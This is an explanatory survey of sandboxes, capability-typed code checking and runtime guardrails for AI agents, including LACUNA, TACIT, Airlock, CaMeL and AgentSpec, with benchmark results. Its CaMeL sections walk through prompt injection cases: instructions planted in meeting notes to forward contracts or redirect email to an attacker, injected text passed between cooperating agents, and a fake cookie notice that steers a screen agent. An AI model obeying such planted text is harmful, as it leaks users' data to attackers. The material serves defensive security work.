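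Sandlock passed all ten of its developers' checks, such as refusing to read a file outside the permitted folders. These checks tested whether the rules worked but included no attempt to break out. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs and side channels from the threats Sandlock addresses. They consider its memory limits adequate for buggy code but weaker than the kernel's own against a deliberate attack. For running code from mutually hostile customers, they recommend a microVM.

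Sandlock also takes some work to use. It requires Linux 6.12 or later, and users have to grant each tool access to its temporary folders. With this setup, Python, Node.js and two common build and test tools ran unmodified, but Wang and Zheng have not yet tested compatibility systematically. Sandlock can control which sites an agent contacts over an encrypted connection, but to control which pages it requests, the user has to install a special certificate in the sandbox.

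### Two hundred short commands

If an agent runs 200 short commands, each in a fresh container that takes 300 milliseconds to start, start-up adds 60 seconds to the job. Sandlock takes 6 milliseconds per start, so it adds 1.2 seconds. Running all 200 commands in a single container adds 0.3 seconds, plus a little for each new process.

Reusing one container is therefore faster than starting even the quickest sandbox 200 times, but files, background programs and changed settings from one command remain for the next. If the third command installs a malicious package, that package can interfere with the remaining 197 commands. All the commands also have the same permissions unless the developer adds another layer of control, so the tests keep the internet access that the installation needed.

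When an agent writes code, later commands depend on files that earlier ones changed, so coding agents commonly get one container for the whole request, as Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*. The agent keeps its files throughout the request, and separate requests do not interfere with one another. A developer can also add a process sandbox inside the container. OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents, does this by limiting file access with Landlock and intercepting network connections with seccomp.

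The 60 seconds spent starting containers matters more when the rest of the job is short. If the model takes two seconds to generate each command, all 200 take 400 seconds. Fresh containers would add 15% to that, and Sandlock 0.3%. But if the model writes one script that starts all 200 commands, it might need only a few seconds, and the user would spend most of the job waiting for containers to start. Action code makes the second case more likely because it puts many steps into one model call.

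### Packages and images

The start-up times in Sandlock's table are for sandboxes with almost nothing to load. Data analysis scripts usually need large packages, which can take much longer to load than the sandbox takes to start.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container for a script using pandas, PyTorch and NLTK, three widely used Python packages, took 17.4 seconds to get ready when none of its files were already on the machine. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0 of those seconds, so replacing the container with something that starts in 6 milliseconds would save little time. A process sandbox on a developer's own computer can avoid the download by using packages already installed there, though Python still has to load them.

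Preparing the right container in advance is hard because agents decide what they need as they go. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first step. Readie handles this with snapshots, which are saved copies of a sandbox's memory after it has loaded a set of packages. A large snapshot covers more scripts but takes longer to restore. In Sivaraman and colleagues' measurements, start-up time came to roughly:

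*0.32 s + 0.0031 s × snapshot size in megabytes + time to load any missing packages*

Readie stores a few dozen snapshots, chosen to minimise the total of this formula over 15,299 past scripts. For each new script, Readie restores the snapshot with the lowest value. It runs each sandbox under gVisor and discards it afterwards, unless the developer asks for a session that keeps variables between scripts.

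Sivaraman and colleagues tested Readie by replaying code that Claude Haiku 5.5 had written for 1,084 data tasks. Start-up took half a second per task, compared with about four seconds in the benchmarks' own sandboxes. Total running time fell by a much smaller proportion, from 4.40 hours to 3.35, because the calculations took most of it. On one set of short questions, the code finished 13 times as fast. These times exclude how long the model took to write the code, so a user would see a smaller improvement.

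Start-up took a larger share of the time in *AgentCgroup* by Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026). Zheng, who also co-wrote Sandlock, and the others ran Claude Code on software repair tasks, each in a container with an image of 3.5 gigabytes on average. Preparing the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of the total time, not counting the download, while the model's reasoning took 40 to 45%. Most of the preparation time went on one step, in which the container software Podman adjusted the ownership of files throughout the image, so the result reflects large images under Podman more than containers in general.

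In the same experiment, Claude Code used about 185 megabytes of memory most of the time, but a test run could raise that to between 2 and 4 gigabytes for a second or two. A company running many agents on one machine with 128 gigabytes could fit only 32 to 64 of them if each reserved enough memory for its peak. According to the gVisor project, virtual machines usually reserve memory in advance, whereas gVisor can take memory as needed and return it afterwards.

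### Airlock: the cost over a whole task

Airlock, from November 2026, is a defence against an agent that has already taken over its virtual machine, including the kernel. It runs the agent in one virtual machine and the software that enforces the rules in another, and the processor isolates the two from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network or disk of its own, so its file and network requests go to the second machine, which holds the passwords, checks each request and keeps a log.

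Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much this adds to 12 tasks involving images, files and web research. The OpenClaw agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did each task six times with Airlock and six times with OpenShell running in a single virtual machine. System time covers local commands, file access and the agent software's own processing.

| Average seconds per task | One virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
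|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 65.9 | 65.2 | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 | 5.5 | +28% |
| System time | 15.5 | 20.7 | +33% |
| Total | 85.7 | 91.4 | +7% |

System time made up 18% of the original total, so a 33% increase in it adds about 6% to the total time. The rest of the difference comes from the model and the remote tools, which vary from run to run. For example, the disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps. On the network-heavy tasks, system time rose by 57% and total time by 9%.

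The 7% overhead comes from adding the second virtual machine. The comparison system already had a container, rules and a supervisor, so the experiment does not show the overhead of sandboxing a previously unprotected agent. Abdollahi and colleagues timed setup separately and did not check whether the agent's work was correct. Processors with the necessary hardware were not yet on sale, so they used a small development board that imitates such a processor. They expect lower overhead on the real hardware.

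Airlock can also send its log to an outside service, where nobody can alter it afterwards. This added another 4% to the total. Each new encrypted web connection waits about a quarter of a second for the service to record it, and a typical task opened about 15.

A sandbox's effect on other jobs also depends on the share of time the agent spends on local work. Choi and colleagues found that local tools took 39% of the time in coding tasks but only 10.5% in web search, where the agent spent most of its time waiting for websites and the model. A sandbox that slowed local work by a third would therefore add about 13% to the time for coding tasks and 3.5% to the time for searches. The overhead would be more noticeable with faster models. If the model calls in the Airlock experiment had taken half as long, the same 5.2 extra seconds of system time would have added about 10%.

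Start-up time matters most when an agent uses a new sandbox for each of many short commands, or when the sandbox must load a large image or many packages. It matters little when one sandbox lasts for a whole task and the user is mostly waiting for the model.

### The user's effort

Many developers use no sandbox, and speed does not seem to be the main reason. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of these agent users, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one.

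Of the 35 respondents, 21 said they had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options and 9 thought the security benefit was not worth the effort (respondents could give several reasons). Six of the seven who had stopped also said the benefit was not worth the effort.

The 33 current and former users reported mostly practical problems. Eight had to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, and eight had trouble with networking, such as when opening a website that the agent was running inside the sandbox. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their computer. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

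These are small numbers from an informal survey. Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis concludes that sandbox use among developers in general is probably well below 38.2%. However, some respondents may have used a sandbox without counting it, because seven of those who had "never" used one said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient.

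Prasakis then built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to address the three most common complaints. When the user types one short command in a project folder, SideKernel starts a microVM with Claude Code installed, makes the folder available inside it, and copies in the user's Claude settings. A program on the host adds the Claude login to outgoing requests, so the agent does not normally hold it. The user can save installed packages for next time, and when the agent starts a local website, the user can open it in a browser without any configuration. The agent has to ask for any file outside the folder, and the user approves the request on the Mac.

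Prasakis wrote 23 tests to compare SideKernel with similar products. The tests covered capabilities such as pasting an image into the agent's session or keeping a package after a restart. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the job, even an awkward one.

| | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
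| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes tied for the top score, but they differ in network controls that matter for safety. SideKernel gained points for conveniences such as copying and pasting between the host and the agent. It lost two points because, unlike Docker Sandboxes, it can't list the sites the agent contacted or permit some sites while blocking the rest. It can only leave internet access open or block everything except Anthropic's own service.

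Prasakis acknowledges the conflict of interest in testing one's own system. Fixing the pass criteria in advance and using yes-or-no scores reduces the room for favouritism in the scoring, but the tests came from the same complaints that had guided SideKernel's design, which gave it an advantage. Every test also counts equally towards the total, and no outside users tried the products. The scores show which features exist but are weak evidence of how easy they are to use.

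SideKernel trades some safety for convenience in two ways. The microVM uses the real project folder, so the agent can read, change or delete anything in it. A malicious agent could also start a harmful service that is reachable from the user's Mac. SideKernel keeps no record of the agent's actions, and nobody has formally reviewed its security. Its hardware boundary protects the rest of the computer well but not the project folder, which is what a coding agent is most likely to damage by mistake.

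Tracekit Box, which Ghosh built on Firecracker, also uses a microVM but gives the agent much less access. The agent works on a copy of the project that leaves out the files that usually hold passwords. Its changes come back as a list of edits, and a separate program accepts or rejects the changes to each file before anything reaches the original. Edits to files that can run automatically later, such as the instructions for a project's automated tests, need the user's explicit consent. The agent gets meaningless placeholders instead of passwords, and software on the host substitutes the real password only in requests to the site it belongs to.

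All this makes more work for the user, who has to list the permitted sites and attach each password to its site. If the agent tries to reach an unlisted site, the connection normally waits up to two minutes for someone to approve it. Tracekit Box also does not screen what the agent sends to permitted sites, so private data can still leak through them.

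## LACUNA: checking generated code before it runs

A sandbox acts while code is running, so when it blocks one step of a script, the earlier steps have already taken effect. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues at EPFL, May 2026) describes a way to check the whole script first and run none of it unless all of it passes. The checker is the ordinary compiler for the programming language Scala 3, with some experimental features switched on.

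### Filling a hole in a program

A developer using LACUNA writes a Scala program and leaves gaps for the model to fill. Each gap is a call to a function named `agent`, with a request in English and the type of result the program needs:

```scala
val primes: List[Int] = agent("the prime numbers in xs")
```

Programmers call such a gap a typed hole. The type here is `List[Int]`, a list of whole numbers.

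When the running program reaches this line, LACUNA sends the model the request, the expected type, the surrounding source code and a list of the variables available at that point. The model replies with Scala code. LACUNA inserts the code into the gap and compiles the result with the same settings as the original program. If the code compiles, the program loads it, runs it and continues with the answer. If not, the model gets the compiler's error messages and tries again. After a set number of failures, the program receives an error, which the developer can handle like any other.

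The model's code can contain loops, define functions and call any tool in scope, because a tool in LACUNA is a function. It can also contain further `agent` calls, which LACUNA fills and checks when the program reaches them. A model can therefore split a job into parts or hand a part to another model without a separate mechanism.

The compiler always checks that every name exists, that each function gets the right kind of data and that the result has the promised type. Scala's capture checking extends this to permissions. As in Cloudflare's isolates, code can reach a file or website only through an object it holds, called a capability. Scala also records capabilities in the types of functions. A function of type `String -> String` takes and returns text and holds no capabilities, while one of type `String ->{io} String` may use the capability `io`. The compiler can therefore reject code that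 needs network access if the program hasn't given it any. It can also reject code that returns a function with a file capability hidden inside, which could otherwise be used after the permission should have ended.

The same types can protect private data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, an earlier system from the same group. It puts private text in a container, and agent code can process the text only with a function that holds no capabilities. Such a function cannot print, save or send the text, and its result stays in the container. A sandbox would miss many leaks of this kind, because the agent may be allowed both to read the private file and to contact the company that runs the model, and the leak happens when it passes data from one to the other.

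Odersky and colleagues tested the container with planted instructions and with users who asked for secrets directly or under a false identity. With the secrets in the container, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked any in 131 trials each. When the secrets were ordinary text, Sonnet leaked them in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. The container did not reduce the number of legitimate tasks the models completed. However, if a task requires a model to read the private text, the developer has to supply a second, trusted model, usually a local one.

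### No half-finished effects from rejected code

Zhao and colleagues describe a program that holds a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns the text "remaining: 50". The compiler rejects the second line, so the first never runs and the balance is still 100. A Python agent running the equivalent code would have changed the balance before the result was found to be unusable.

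This all-or-nothing property covers only code that the compiler rejects. A script that passes can still stop halfway, for example because the disk is full or a website doesn't respond. Nested `agent` calls can also leave work half done, because LACUNA checks the inner code only when the outer code reaches it. If the model never produces inner code that passes, the changes the outer code has already made remain.

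### Three scripts that delete temporary files

Suppose a developer wants an agent to clear out a project's temporary files and return the number deleted. The developer puts two objects in scope. `project` can list and read everything in the project folder but has no delete function. `tmp` covers only the folder `/project/tmp`, and its files can be deleted. The model might write this:

```scala
val files = tmp.walk().filter(f => !f.isDirectory)
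files.foreach(f => f.delete())
files.size
```

The compiler accepts it, because `walk` lists the files under `tmp` and those files have a delete function. A careless model might instead search the whole project for files with "tmp" in their names:

```scala
val files = project.walk().filter(f => f.name.contains("tmp"))
files.foreach(f => f.delete())
files.size
```

This would delete a file named `tmp_budget_final.csv` anywhere in the project. The compiler rightly rejects it, because files reached through `project` have no delete function. It also rejects the following script:

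```scala
val files = project.walk().filter(f =>
  !f.isDirectory && f.path.startsWith("/project/tmp/"))
files.foreach(f => f.delete())
files.size
```

This script is safe and picks out exactly the files that the first script deletes. But the compiler checks types, not the text of file paths, and that text doesn't exist until the program runs. The compiler therefore finds the same error in the last two scripts.

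A better checker could recognise this particular pattern, but no checker can recognise every safe script. Suppose one always gave the right answer. Adding a final line that deletes the project to a harmless program makes it unsafe only if the original program eventually finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. A checker that always gives an answer and never passes an unsafe script must therefore reject some safe ones.

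The check often reduces flexibility only by requiring another attempt, since the model can read the error message and rewrite the third script as the first. The loss is greater when no acceptable version exists. If the temporary files were scattered across the project, the developer would have to let the agent delete anything in the project or add a check that runs later. TACIT checks paths at run time. Its compiler accepts a script that builds a path as it runs, and its file library refuses any path outside the permitted folder. This lets more scripts pass, but a refusal can again come after the script has deleted some files.

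Odersky and colleagues show that models run into false rejections. In one case, a model wrote a short function to print the first few lines of a file. The function's type didn't state that a file object carries access to the disk, so the compiler rejected the script even though it was harmless. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues report what share of rejected scripts would have been safe to run, so LACUNA's false positive rate is unknown.

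### The guarantee and its assumptions

Any script LACUNA runs uses only the names and capabilities available at that point in the program and returns the type of result the developer asked for. This holds even if an attacker controls the model, because the compiler applies the same rules to malicious code. Attackers can still influence what the script does, but only within the permissions it already has.

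The guarantee depends on several things:

- The compiler, the software that runs the compiled code and the developer's own program must all work as intended. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues have yet to extend them to all the rules that agent code must obey.
- The developer must switch on capture checking and Scala's safe mode, which forbids ways around the type system. Without safe mode, Zhao and colleagues advise treating the code as untrusted.
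- The developer must grant no more access than the task needs. The compiler enforces these limits but doesn't choose them.

The guarantee does not cover scripts that run forever or use too much memory, so LACUNA needs separate time and resource limits. It also does not cover outside programs such as git, which the Scala compiler cannot check. Odersky and colleagues recommend running those in a sandbox. Timing leaks, in which a script reveals a secret by how long it takes to run, are also excluded.

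### Success rates, retries and time

Zhao and colleagues first ran about 400 test cases without a model, some with valid code and some with mistakes that agents commonly make. The compiler handled all of them as intended. They then compared LACUNA with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations. Each model attempted each of the 392 tasks once.

| Tasks solved | Tool calls | LACUNA |
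|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

The DeepSeek result is 14 points, or about 55 tasks, below tool calls, so Zhao and colleagues are too generous in describing it as "on par". On the retail tasks alone, the rate fell from 80.9% to 58.8%.

In these conversations, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code DeepSeek wrote for retail tasks, and each task needed an average of 7.1 extra attempts. Gemini's rejection rate ranged from 3.2% on retail tasks to 89% on telecom tasks, where most turns made no progress. Both are small, cheap models, and stronger ones would probably write better Scala.

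On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions, DeepSeek answered 27.1% correctly, Gemini 26.2% and GPT-5.4 mini 9.2%. The compiler rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek's code, and two-thirds of the questions needed no retry. Zhao and colleagues conclude that checking did not reduce accuracy, but they ran no comparison with tool calls on these questions.

They also tested LACUNA against prompt injection on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The attacker succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials, 7 of them with Gemini. They don't report how often attacks succeeded against the same agents without protection, so it's hard to say how many LACUNA stopped. They link the successes to the limits of the guarantee, which does not stop an attacker from misusing access that the task legitimately needs.

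The results also omit the time LACUNA adds. Once it has warmed up, TACIT's compiler checks a typical script in less than a second, so most of the delay comes from asking the model to try again. If a model call took two seconds and a check one second, the 7.1 extra attempts on a retail task would add about 21 seconds to the conversation.

TACIT did better on the same benchmark. Across three models and two types of task, agents that wrote checked Scala had success rates 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than agents that used tool calls, and at most 7.93% of scripts needed a retry. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of SWE-bench, success fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. TACIT keeps the usual agent loop and checks only the scripts, whereas in LACUNA the model's code also directs the agent. This difference may explain much of LACUNA's lower score, although the two experiments used different models.

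### Checking each effect against a specification

A run-time check can use the actual file path, so it could allow the third deletion script. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes this kind of check for device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware. The paper assumes that the driver is written by a model that may be malicious, and that some of the driver's actions are irreversible.

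In this design, the generated driver can only propose actions. Only a handwritten mediator, which stays the same when the driver changes, can control the device. The mediator also contains a specification, a short set of rules for what each operation should do.

Suppose the operating system requests a write of eight blocks to a disk, starting at block 100. The mediator passes the request to the driver. The driver requests a list of free places in the device's queue, and the mediator returns the list with a single-use token. The driver sends the token back with a proposed command, but the command names block 200 instead of 100. An ordinary permission check would allow this command because block 200 is a valid address and the data comes from the right place. The mediator, however, compares the command with the original request and rejects it before anything reaches the disk. If the command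 had matched, the mediator would have carried it out and recorded the result.

Mediating each effect is more precise than LACUNA's check. A capability for the temporary folder lets a script delete any file in it, but a mediator could keep a list of the files the user named and refuse to delete any others. But a mediator handles effects one at a time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a series of approved writes is not all-or-nothing, so a refusal can leave the job half done.

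The mediator also needs effects that it can interpret. A command to write a block clearly belongs to a write request. But when a file system changes a block of directory data, it could be creating, renaming or removing a folder. To determine which, the mediator would have to reconstruct much of the file system's own work. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking at the same level as the specification. For an agent, a request to delete an invoice is much easier to check than the raw database writes that carry it out.

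Hu and colleagues criticise checks before execution because a proof must be redone for each new version of a program and fails silently if one of its assumptions is wrong. The first criticism barely applies to LACUNA, which runs the same compiler on every script and doesn't ask the model for a proof. The second applies fully, since a compiler bug could let a harmful script through and nothing in LACUNA would catch it later. Hu and colleagues have not built their own system, so the overhead of approving every effect one after another is still unknown.

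### Checking that tools use their sandboxes

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, combine checks before and during execution. Their prototype, built at Brown University, examines the tools an agent calls, not the code the agent writes. They address the problem that a tool may do more than described. For example, a tool for saving a file might also send usage data to its developer.

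The Brown prototype first analyses the tool's code and lists every way it can affect files or the network. This is enough to enforce a rule such as "no network access", but not "write only in the workspace", because the tool receives the file path when the agent calls it. So the tool's developer wraps each file or network operation in its own small sandbox, which receives its rules from the user's side with every call. The prototype then analyses the code again to confirm that no operation bypasses its sandbox and that nothing in the tool can alter the rules before they reach the sandbox.

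Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one scenario, an agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. This is harmless unless the file contains a secret key. Without protection, Claude Haiku 4.5 published the key.

| | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
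| No protection | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Brown prototype (code analysis plus small sandboxes) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Code analysis alone failed for the same reason that Scala's compiler rejected the third deletion script. The analysis could not determine where a file write would go, so it blocked every write. The single sandbox had one fixed set of rules, which could not distinguish a settings file that contained a key from one that did not.

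Adam and colleagues use six hand-picked cases to show how the parts work together. These cases don't show how often the combination would make mistakes, and the paper reports no timings. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make analysis easier. Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections for Python and JavaScript, the languages of many agent tools. When a tool runs on someone else's server, the approach also needs special hardware to prove that the server is running the analysed code.

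### Someone has to write the specification

All three systems need a person to state what the code may do. In LACUNA, the developer does this by choosing types and capabilities. Hu and colleagues' system requires a written specification for each kind of device. The Brown prototype relies on an existing policy for each call. If writing these rules took as long as writing the program, generating code would save little time.

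The usual reply is that people can write the rules once and reuse them. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new field, such as airline bookings, needs a few hundred more to describe its functions. Those added lines are about as long as the descriptions that ordinary tool calls require. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a driver's specification stays the same however often the model rewrites the code.

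The reply works well for general rules, such as what a file is and which functions need network access, but less well for the permissions of a particular task. Someone still has to decide whether the agent may delete files in a given folder for that task. Adam and colleagues suggest that a model could write these policies from the user's request, but then the protection depends partly on a model's judgement again. Reuse also spreads mistakes, because if a specification wrongly permits an action, the mediator will permit it for every version of the driver.

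TACIT also requires work that isn't included in the line counts. For the AgentDojo tests, Odersky and colleagues gave the models long instructions about Scala's pitfalls. These included a warning that if code fails while processing private data, TACIT hides the error in case it reveals something, so the user may see an empty result with no explanation. EPFL and the software company VirtusLab are now building a permanent personal agent on TACIT, named CapybaraClaw, according to Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*. That project should better show how much effort everyday use takes.

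### Safe code can still be wrong

A script can respect every permission and still do the wrong thing. The first deletion script would pass even if the user had left the only copy of a report in the temporary folder. A script that deleted nothing and returned the number 12 would also pass. Zhao and colleagues write that such errors don't trigger a retry, because LACUNA regenerates code only when the compiler rejects it. They suggest more detailed types that describe properties of the result, such as the range a number must fall within. These types would catch some wrong answers, but the developer would have more to specify.

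Running the code in a sandbox doesn't show that it is correct either. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe a research assistant that runs the Python it writes before giving it to a scientist. They warn that a script can finish without an error and still use the wrong variable, apply the wrong formula or misread a unit. Their system labels each piece of code as executed, compiled or only checked for style and syntax, to show the scientist how far it has been tested. When the code draws a chart, the system also returns the chart, because a person can spot a mislabelled axis more easily than a wrong number in a sentence.

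## CaMeL and AgentSpec: rules enforced while the agent works

LACUNA checks a script's types before the script has read any files or messages, but some rules depend on their contents. For example, to enforce "send contracts only to known contacts", a guardrail needs the recipient's address, which the agent may find halfway through the job in a file that an outsider has edited. CaMeL and AgentSpec enforce rules while the agent works. CaMeL tracks data through a running program, and AgentSpec checks each proposed action against a list of rules.

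### Following one request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. A model normally receives its user's request and any emails or web pages as one stream of text, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it take instructions only from the request. CaMeL gives the request to one model and the emails or web pages to another. It extends a 2023 design by the programmer Simon Willison, who explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

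Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he wanted after their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The first model, known as the privileged model, sees the request and a description of the available tools. It never sees the notes. It writes a program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting_notes")
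address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", notes, EmailAddress)
title = ask_reader("Which document does Bob want?", notes, str)
document = find_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls the second, quarantined model, which reads the notes but has no tools. This model can only return a value of the type the program requests, such as an email address.

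An interpreter for a restricted version of Python then runs the program. It labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. These labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, carry over to anything computed from that value. Because `address` came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. The policy might always allow the agent to read files but allow an email only if the recipient is a known contact. If the notes give Bob's usual address, CaMeL sends the email, but if the address is unfamiliar, it can ask the user.

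Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes that tells the agent to forward every contract to Eve. The quarantined model may follow this instruction, but it cannot send anything, and the program contains no line that forwards contracts. A subtler attacker gives Eve's address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model returns Eve's address, and the program runs as written. Willison's 2023 design would have sent Eve the document, but CaMeL stops the email because the address came from an untrusted file and Eve is not a known contact.

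The interpreter would also stop the email if Bob really had a new address, because the notes are the only evidence either way, and the user would then have to decide. CaMeL strictly limits which tool calls can happen, but its protection against false data depends on the policy and, in hard cases, on the user.

### Tasks lost and attacks stopped

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL's published AgentDojo results with those of an unprotected agent using GPT-4o. (They took the published figures because they could not fully reproduce them.)

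| | No protection | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |

CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with a new defence of the same name. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL worked, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Some of the gap may come from the extra code that connected CaMeL to the test.

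CaMeL fails at some tasks partly because the privileged model must write the program without seeing any data. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, but CaMeL needs every tool's output format documented in advance. It also cannot handle a request such as "do everything on the list Alice emailed me", because the steps are in the email. This limitation is deliberate, and Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper that recommends several similar designs, all of which give up the ability to solve arbitrary tasks in return for security.

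In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent hands parts of a professional task to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In a second test, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model.

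| Attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in these tests CaMeL prevented no attacks and reduced the number of tasks the model completed. The case for still using CaMeL with such a model is that its limit on tool calls holds however persuasive the planted text is. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, but a real attacker can keep rewriting an attack until it works. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which such attackers had some success against every leading model.

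They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating the two models. A policy that stopped emails to unfamiliar addresses would have caught more false data but probably caused more tasks to fail.

### CaMeL with several agents

A few attacks succeeded even though every agent had its own copy of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain why with a system that has a coordinator agent, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends messages. The user wants a summary of job applicants sent to Julie on Slack, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

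The first two agents safely handle the planted text as data. The coordinator then asks the third agent to send Julie the summary, and pastes the summary into the message. The third agent's privileged model treats the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and writes a program that also emails the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such system can fail in this way if it has at least one untrusted source and its agents can pass results to one another. They solve this by sending instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data travels in variables that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. No attack in the test succeeded against this version, which lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest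 models.

### From screens to compile-and-execute

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model has to plan for every window and pop-up before seeing any of them. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The agents kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks.

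Attackers could also misdirect these agents without adding a new action. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering, because false data determines which of the program's existing paths runs. A policy is hard to write here, since a click at a given point on the screen might open a menu or delete a file.

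Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that web agents call named functions, such as one that searches a shop and one that adds a product to the cart, instead of clicking. Web pages mix text from sellers, reviewers and advertisers, and an ordinary web agent reads it all just before choosing its next action. In their compile-and-execute design, a model writes a complete program from the user's request and a description of the site's functions. The program then runs with no further planning. As in CaMeL, the program can call a quarantined model to interpret text.

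For example, a user might want the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200. The program searches the shop, discards anything over $200 and adds the highest-rated remaining pair to the cart. An instruction planted in a review to buy a $2,000 pair has no effect, because the program compares the prices as numbers. But if the program uses a quarantined model to judge reviews, an attacker could still influence which pair under $200 it picks.

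Six annotators examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and judged whether someone could write the program for each task in advance. They judged that 81% needed only ordinary code, that 19% also needed a quarantined model, for instance to find dissatisfied customers, and that none needed a new plan partway through. Piet and colleagues ran no agent to test these judgements, which also assume that every site offers a complete set of functions. The actual interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of the forum tasks.

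Developers could create the missing functions by automating a browser, but they would have to update them whenever the site changed. If a model wrote the functions while reading live pages, a planted review could also corrupt them, and the damage would carry over to every later task.

Fixed programs handle unexpected situations poorly. If the user types "furnture", an ordinary agent corrects the spelling when the search finds nothing, while a fixed program may just return an empty list. Piet and colleagues suggest that the program stop and report the error, or that the model write a new program from the error code without seeing the page. As a last resort, the user could let an ordinary agent take over with fewer permissions.

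### AgentSpec: trigger, condition and response

CaMeL changes how an agent plans, whereas AgentSpec works with an existing agent and intercepts its actions. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language in which each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. Apart from its name, this is one of their rules for an agent that runs Python:

```
rule @confirm_web_text
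trigger
    PythonREPL
check
    request_untrusted_source
    write_to_io
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The rule triggers just before the agent runs a Python script. It checks whether the script contacts a website that is not on an approved list and whether it prints or writes out data. If both are true, AgentSpec pauses and asks the user whether to continue. A rule can instead stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider is the weakest response because the model may repeat its mistake.

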